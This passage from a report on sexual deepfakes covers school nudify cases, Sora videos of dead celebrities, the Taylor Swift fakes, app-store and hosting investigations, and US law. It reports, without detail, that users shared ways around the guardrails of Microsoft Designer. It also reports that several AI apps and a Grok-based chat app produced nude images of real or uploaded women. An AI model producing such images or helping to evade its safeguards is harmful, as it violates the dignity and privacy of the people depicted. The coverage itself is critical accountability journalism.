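No one has a reliable count of school cases. 60 Minutes found nearly 30 in the United States over 20 months, but could only find cases that had become public. A George Mason University survey suggests the real number is far higher. More than half of the 557 American teenagers surveyed said they had made at least one image with a nudify tool. A third said someone had made and shared a nude image of them without permission. Georgia Wells and Rachel Wolfe reported these figures in a 2026 Wall Street Journal story that To Vima reprinted.

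Chad Steel, who led the study, said the share using the tools was "way higher than I thought it would be." In a random sample of this size, chance would shift the results by only about four percentage points. How the researchers recruited the teenagers and what the teenagers counted as a nudified image matter more. A teenager who made such an image also may not have made it of a classmate. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who studies AI-made child abuse images, told the Inquirer in February 2026 that the problem was not at "epidemic levels in schools just yet." The survey is good evidence that use of these tools is widespread, but one study is not enough to establish that a third of American teenagers are victims.

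Wells and Wolfe also found victims whom schools and police had failed in more mundane ways. In Hingham, Massachusetts, police told a mother to upload the fake nude of her daughter to a website that gets such images taken down. But federal law barred the police from sending her a nude image of a minor, so they gave her a black-and-white printout. In Indianapolis, boys in Angela Tipton's eighth-grade class made a fake nude of her, their teacher, and passed it around. Johansson could count on viewers to assume that such images of her were fake, but Tipton said that "to the middle-schoolers I taught, the deepfake is real." She moved to another district and now plans to change her name and leave the state.

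### Sora and the families of the dead

*How OpenAI videos of dead celebrities are leaving their families horrified*, an October 2025 story by Harwell and Tatum Hunter, is about AI videos of famous people who can no longer object. OpenAI had released Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos, on September 30. Its rules barred videos of living public figures without their consent, but allowed "historical figures." The story opens with Ilyasah Shabazz, who did not want to look at the videos of her father, Malcolm X. The videos showed him telling crude jokes, wrestling Martin Luther King Jr. and talking about soiling himself.

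Shabazz called it "deeply disrespectful and hurtful" to see her father's image used so carelessly when he had "dedicated his life to truth," according to People of Color in Tech (2025). Some users meant their videos as tributes, but relatives did not necessarily welcome them. Zelda Williams asked fans to stop sending her videos of her father, the actor Robin Williams, and King's daughter Bernice wrote that she felt the same about videos of her father. Kelly Carlin, the daughter of the comedian George Carlin, received daily emails about such videos and found it "overwhelming, and depressing," according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025).

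*Everything is fake on Silicon Valley's hottest new social network* (2025) describes the Post's tests of Sora's guardrails at launch, which produced fake footage of John F. Kennedy and videos of real people dressed as Nazi generals. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted the article without a byline, so it is safest to credit the tests to the Post rather than to Harwell. OpenAI said it had added protections against nudity and graphic violence in videos of real people, but they didn't stop every sexual video. The YouTuber Justine Ezarik let anyone on Sora use her face and asked people not to abuse it. An account called "JustineLover" soon posted clips of her getting splattered with sticky white liquid. The account later came down.

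Like sexual deepfakes, the videos of Malcolm X and King let strangers decide what a real person would appear to say and do, and people who had never agreed to it had to ask them to stop. But the videos were not sexual, few viewers could have mistaken them for real footage, and they could not make the dead men lose a job or fear going to school. The families also had more power than most victims of sexual deepfakes. In California, heirs control the commercial use of a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death. King's estate got OpenAI to block videos of him within about three weeks of Sora's launch. By contrast, one parent told 60 Minutes it took more than eight months to get Snapchat accounts that had shared AI nudes taken down. Snapchat said it could not find the parent's request.

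OpenAI made several changes that October. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* reported that users were complaining about constant refusals barely a week after the launch. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that rights holders would be able to opt in to having likenesses appear, rather than having them included by default. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* quoted OpenAI's joint statement with King's estate, in which the company said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but that their estates should have the final say. In practice, estates had less control than this suggested. By December, representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask OpenAI to block those figures' likenesses, AFP reported in The Star's *AI resurrections of dead celebrities amuse and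 rankle* (2025), but Farid warned that other celebrities remained exposed.

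## The Taylor Swift images and the response of platforms, app stores and lawmakers

In January 2024, X removed the most viral fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift in less than a day, faster than OpenAI later acted on the King videos, but the images had already drawn tens of millions of views. Harwell had described the same problem five years earlier. This time, the White House and the head of Microsoft responded within days.

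### The Swift images, January 2024

The pictures were online well before most people heard about them. Ben Decker of the threat-intelligence group Memetica said that one had appeared by January 6. He linked them to a campaign to make sexual AI images of famous women, which had begun on fringe sites the year before, according to the Associated Press' *X pauses some Taylor Swift searches as deepfake explicit images spread* (2024). People on anonymous message boards were sharing ways to get around the guardrails of image generators, especially Microsoft Designer.

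404 Media reported that the images had come from Telegram and that someone may have made them with Designer. NBC News' *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* pointed to a watermark from an older website known for fake celebrity nudes. Both accounts could be right, since one person could have made the images and another could have added the watermark and reposted them, but neither proves that the images came from Designer.

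A fan named Katherine Ernst saw the images on Reddit on Sunday, January 21, and reported them. Reddit eventually took them down, but Ernst saw them appear on other sites. On Wednesday a verified user posted some on X. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* quotes a report by The Verge that this post drew more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts in about 17 hours before X suspended the account. NBC News reported 27 million views in 19 hours. The two outlets may have counted different posts or checked at different times.

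Swift's fans filled X with ordinary pictures of her and the phrase "Protect Taylor Swift" so that people searching for the fakes would find those instead. They also reported the accounts that were sharing the fakes. Matilda, a 21-year-old in London, joined "taydefenders," an 80-person group chat for finding and reporting the images. X removed some of the most-shared posts she reported but told her that others didn't break its rules, and she called the process "hit and miss." Fans credited their mass reporting with getting the images taken down. It probably helped, but X said its own teams were removing the images too, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each effort contributed.

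X then blocked searches for Swift's name over the weekend, but the block was easy to get around. On Monday, January 29, the Associated Press found that searching for her name produced an error message, while searching for it in quotation marks brought up posts as usual. CBS News also found people reaching the fakes by changing their search terms. X lifted the block that evening, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Taylor Swift searches return to X after temporary block* (2024). Decker thought the block was a stopgap for a company that couldn't be sure it had found every copy.

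Only Microsoft's response addressed how people make such images. SiliconANGLE (2024), citing 404 Media, reported that the company closed a loophole in Designer and strengthened its filters on text prompts. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called the episode "alarming and terrible." White House press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre also called it alarming. She wanted social media companies to enforce "their own rules" and Congress to consider legislation, according to *White House deplores ‘alarming’ sexually-explicit AI-generated images of Taylor Swift* (Sink, 2024).

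These measures did little for anyone else. In February, an NBC News story excerpted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024) described X as "a breeding ground for nonconsensual deepfakes" in the weeks since the Swift images. X's search block covered only Swift's name, and few women have so many fans to report fakes for them.

### Harwell's part in the Post's coverage

Harwell contributed to one of the Post's two widely reprinted articles on the episode, and was probably not the main author of either. The first, about Swift's fans, includes the interviews with Matilda and Ernst. An unofficial copy, *How Taylor Swifts legions of fans fought back against fake nudes*, ends with "Drew Harwell and Elahe Izadi contributed to this report." The Portland Press Herald reprint omits that line. The second article, an explainer that the Sun Journal reprinted, credits Samantha Chery as a contributor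 and doesn't mention Harwell.

None of these copies lists a main author. Newspapers normally use a contributor line for reporters who supplied material to a story someone else wrote, and this one doesn't show what Harwell supplied. Both articles are therefore best cited as the Post's coverage.

The article about the fans makes a small error when it says a 2019 study found that 96 percent of deepfake images were nonconsensual pornography. The study, by the company now called Sensity, counted videos, not images.

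### Search engines and web hosts

Harwell's 2018 investigation had already shown why removing fakes from one site at a time doesn't get rid of them. That September, Google began letting people ask it to block search results that falsely showed them nude or in a sexual situation. This makes a fake harder to find, but the victim has to discover it first, and the page stays up. Reddit and Pornhub banned deepfakes the same year, but users moved to forums on the loosely moderated sites 8chan and Voat and to websites devoted to deepfakes, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reprint describes.

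The replacements grew much larger than what Reddit had removed. MrDeepfakes, which started in 2018 after Reddit's ban, had about 12 million monthly users by November 2023. People uploaded more than 143,000 videos that year to the 40 most popular sites for faked videos, and those videos drew over 4.2 billion views, according to research cited in the Sun Journal reprint. The bans didn't stop the trade, but they had some value because they kept deepfakes away from people who weren't looking for them.

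Pressure on the companies that keep such sites online may work better. MrDeepfakes shut down in May 2025 and blamed a "critical service provider" that had stopped working with it. Journalists from several publications had also been investigating the site, so the provider's decision may not have been the only reason.

The most detailed look at these companies came out in September 2026. Hany Farid, who had urged technology companies to slow down in Harwell's 2018 story, wrote the study with Sophie Nightingale and Sarah Morgan of Lancaster University. Over six weeks in February and March they collected 400 web addresses through keyword searches and Google Alerts, and found 88 sites that were actively hosting nonconsensual intimate imagery. They then used public records and web-analysis tools to see which companies served each one. Cole (2026), in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake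 Abuse, New Study Finds*, reported that five names dominated:

- Cloudflare provided the most services, including hosting and the network that delivers pages to visitors.
- Google supplied advertising space and security certificates to most of the sites.
- Namecheap was the main seller of their web addresses.
- WordPress was the most common software for running them.
- Proton handled email.

Google, WordPress, Cloudflare, Namecheap and Proton all forbid illegal uses of their services. Google told Cole that it couldn't investigate without a list of the sites, and that it blocks ads on pages with nonconsensual sexual content. A WordPress spokesperson said WordPress is free software that anyone can install, not a host. Farid answered that this is true of WordPress.org, but that WordPress.com, a related business, does host websites. Cloudflare, Namecheap and Proton didn't respond.

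WordPress has a point, because some of these services give companies more power over the sites than others. A site that loses its email provider can find another in an afternoon, and nobody can take back open-source software that a site already runs. Losing a host or a delivery network is more disruptive, and losing advertising removes a reason to run the site. Cloudflare and Google could probably do the most against these sites. The study also provides little information about private victims, since most of the pictures on the 88 sites showed actresses, singers and women in politics or activism, and fakes that students pass around on Snapchat never reach such sites.

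### App stores

Apple and Google have more direct control over apps than over websites, because they review each app before listing it. Both ban apps that digitally undress people. In January 2026, shortly after X promised to restrict Grok, a tech watchdog group called the Tech Transparency Project tested how well the two companies enforced those bans.

The Tech Transparency Project searched Apple's and Google's app stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress," and added apps from a list that CNBC had shared. It uploaded AI-made pictures of women who don't exist and asked each app to undress them or put their faces on nude bodies. *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* reported 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Of these, 38 were in both stores, for a total of 64 different apps. One app, DreamFace, turned a picture of a woman in a sweater and jeans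 into a video of her dancing topless. Apple's store rated the app suitable for children aged 9 and up.

An analytics firm estimated that the 64 apps had more than 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. Many of the apps are general video editors or face-swap toys, so most of their customers may never have used them to undress someone. The group also counted apps that only put women in bikinis, and it judged some apps by the templates they advertised because they had no free features to test. The revenue still matters because Apple and Google take up to 30 percent of what users pay inside an app.

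The group's investigation led Apple and Google to remove more than half of the apps it had listed in each store. Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28, though the group counted 27, and Google removed 31. Neither company would comment to the group.

In April the Tech Transparency Project tested whether the stores were leading people to nudify apps. Using new accounts, it searched for seven terms, ranging from "deepnude" to the more innocent "face swap," and tried the top ten results for each. According to its report, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, 18 of the 46 different apps in Apple's results and 20 of the 49 in Google's could show a woman nude or scantily clad. When a tester had typed only "AI NS," Apple's search box suggested "image to video ai nsfw," which led to several more.

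Both stores also sold ads for such apps. A search for "adult AI" in Apple's store returned an ad for Movely, the app the Radnor student said he had bought months earlier. The tester highlighted a woman's shirt, typed "topless," and got four pictures of her nude from the waist up. One app advertised in Google's store offered a template for "forced sex" that worked from an uploaded portrait.

Apple removed 15 apps and again declined to comment. Google removed seven, and said it had suspended many of the apps the group identified and was still reviewing others. The group had found 31 apps rated suitable for minors. Google said an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the age ratings in its store.

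The January investigation had some lasting effect. When the Tech Transparency Project retested DreamFace and two other apps, all three refused to make nudes but still put women in bikinis. Developers disagreed about whether that was a problem. Kindroid, an app for creating AI companions, told the group that "swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition." Google's rules are stricter and cover "minimally clothed" people in suggestive poses.

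The April tests also exposed a weakness in policing one app at a time. Grok's own app rejected requests to undress people, so the group left it out of the count. But a Tokyo developer's chat app, which used Grok to make its images, produced a topless picture on request. The developer said he hadn't known Grok could do this, and he tightened the settings.

### Laws before the Take It Down Act

Victims in 2018 had no law that fit their situation. Lawyers told Harwell that victims could try harassment or defamation claims, restraining orders or takedown notices, but only if they knew enough about who had made the fake. Prosecutors also improvised, charging a California man in 2016 with 11 counts of identity theft for allegedly putting his ex-wife's image into online porn. Legal experts warned that the First Amendment might protect deepfakes made from public photos because they are new creations.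 Danielle Citron said that fighting deepfakes without a real deterrent was "a game of whack-a-mole," so she wanted a criminal law against "invasions of sexual privacy."

By the time of the Swift images, at least nine states had passed laws on deepfakes, though some of these laws covered election fakes rather than sexual ones. Some let victims press criminal charges, while others only let them sue, which doesn't help a woman who can't identify whom to sue. Representative Joseph Morelle of New York had introduced a bill in 2023 to make sharing sexual deepfakes a federal crime, but Congress hadn't passed it. According to the Portland Press Herald reprint, platforms had little legal reason to act because Section 230, a federal law, shields websites from liability for what their users post.

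### The Take It Down Act

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. Citron had asked for much of what it contains. The act makes it a federal crime to publish a sexually explicit deepfake of an identifiable adult without that person's consent, if the image isn't a matter of public concern and the publisher either meant to cause harm or did cause it. Threatening to publish one is also a crime, and the act covers real intimate images as well as fake ones. It does not punish someone who makes a fake and keeps it private, or a company that sells a tool for making them.

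The second part took effect in May 2026. It requires platforms to give victims a way to request removal and to take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission can penalize companies that don't comply. For most victims this is a large improvement, at least in principle, since platforms had sometimes taken months to act or never replied. But an image can spread widely in 48 hours. X took down the most viral Swift post after about 17 hours, which would have met the deadline.

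The act's definition of an intimate image leaves out much of what people made with Grok. Padilla explained in *Will Musk’s Grok Be Held Accountable for Flood of Sexualized, Fake Images* that the definition includes uncovered genitals, the pubic area, the anus and women's nipples. It also includes sexual acts. An ordinary bikini picture shows none of these, even if it is humiliating. The Radnor videos may fall outside the act too, if they showed only what the boy reportedly admitted to. Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher, thought many of the skimpiest Grok images could still be illegal. She urged women to request removal, because a platform that fears a penalty has good reason to delete a picture that might be illegal.

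Prosecutors have begun to use the act's criminal provisions. An Ohio man pleaded guilty in the first federal case over AI deepfakes. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized two web addresses, CFake.com and SOCFake.com, which prosecutors called the first such seizure under the act. French investigators found about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The victims included heads of state, legislators, journalists and athletes. Users could browse by tags such as "rape" and "slave."

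In the site's terms, any celebrity who objected was asked why she felt disadvantaged when "practically every female celebrity in the world" was there too. The anonymous site owner in Harwell's 2018 story had similarly thought that fame made women acceptable targets.

Seizing a web address doesn't delete the files behind it, so an operator abroad can often reopen under a new name. CFake is less likely to reopen because the case involved three countries. Italian police tipped off the Americans and shared evidence with France, where police arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice and accused him of helping to run the site. CFake was large, with 200,000 user accounts and 4 million views a month according to TechSpot, but it made up only a small part of the market.

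Two other measures would fill some of the gaps. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible in federal court without waiting for a prosecutor. The Senate has passed it, but as of late November 2026 the House had not scheduled a vote. A right to sue would be most useful to someone like Francesca Mani, who knows which school the images came from. It would have done little for the woman in Harwell's commissioned video, because the person who requested it vanished. The other measure, a Minnesota law that xAI has challenged, targets nudify tools themselves.

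### The free-speech objection

Opponents of broad bans argue that a fake video is still a form of expression. The Post's explainer, as reprinted in the Sun Journal, cites the Princeton Legal Journal for the view that banning all deepfakes could violate the First Amendment. That is a good argument against a total ban, which would cover satire and the Nicolas Cage face swaps. It is much weaker against the Take It Down Act's criminal provisions, which apply only to explicit images of identifiable people who didn't consent, and exempt matters of public concern.

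Supporters of punishing deepfakes can also cite existing limits on speech, such as defamation law, and court decisions on real intimate images, though neither is a perfect comparison. Defamation requires a false claim, and a site that labels its pictures as fakes may not be making one. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld that state's ban on sharing real intimate images without consent, but such laws protect private facts, which a fake doesn't reveal. The better argument is that a woman should be able to decide whether strangers see her in a sexual scene, whether or not the body is hers. Ayyub's and Sarkeesian's accounts support this argument, because the harm they described didn't depend on viewers believing the video.

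The 48-hour rule will also tend to make companies remove too much, because a platform that leaves up an illegal image risks a penalty, while one that deletes a legal image usually risks only a complaint. Someone could exploit this to get rid of a news photo or a cartoon by calling it an intimate image. Pfefferkorn's advice about bikini pictures relies on the same incentive, which can help a woman whose picture falls just outside the definition, or a politician who wants an embarrassing but lawful image removed.
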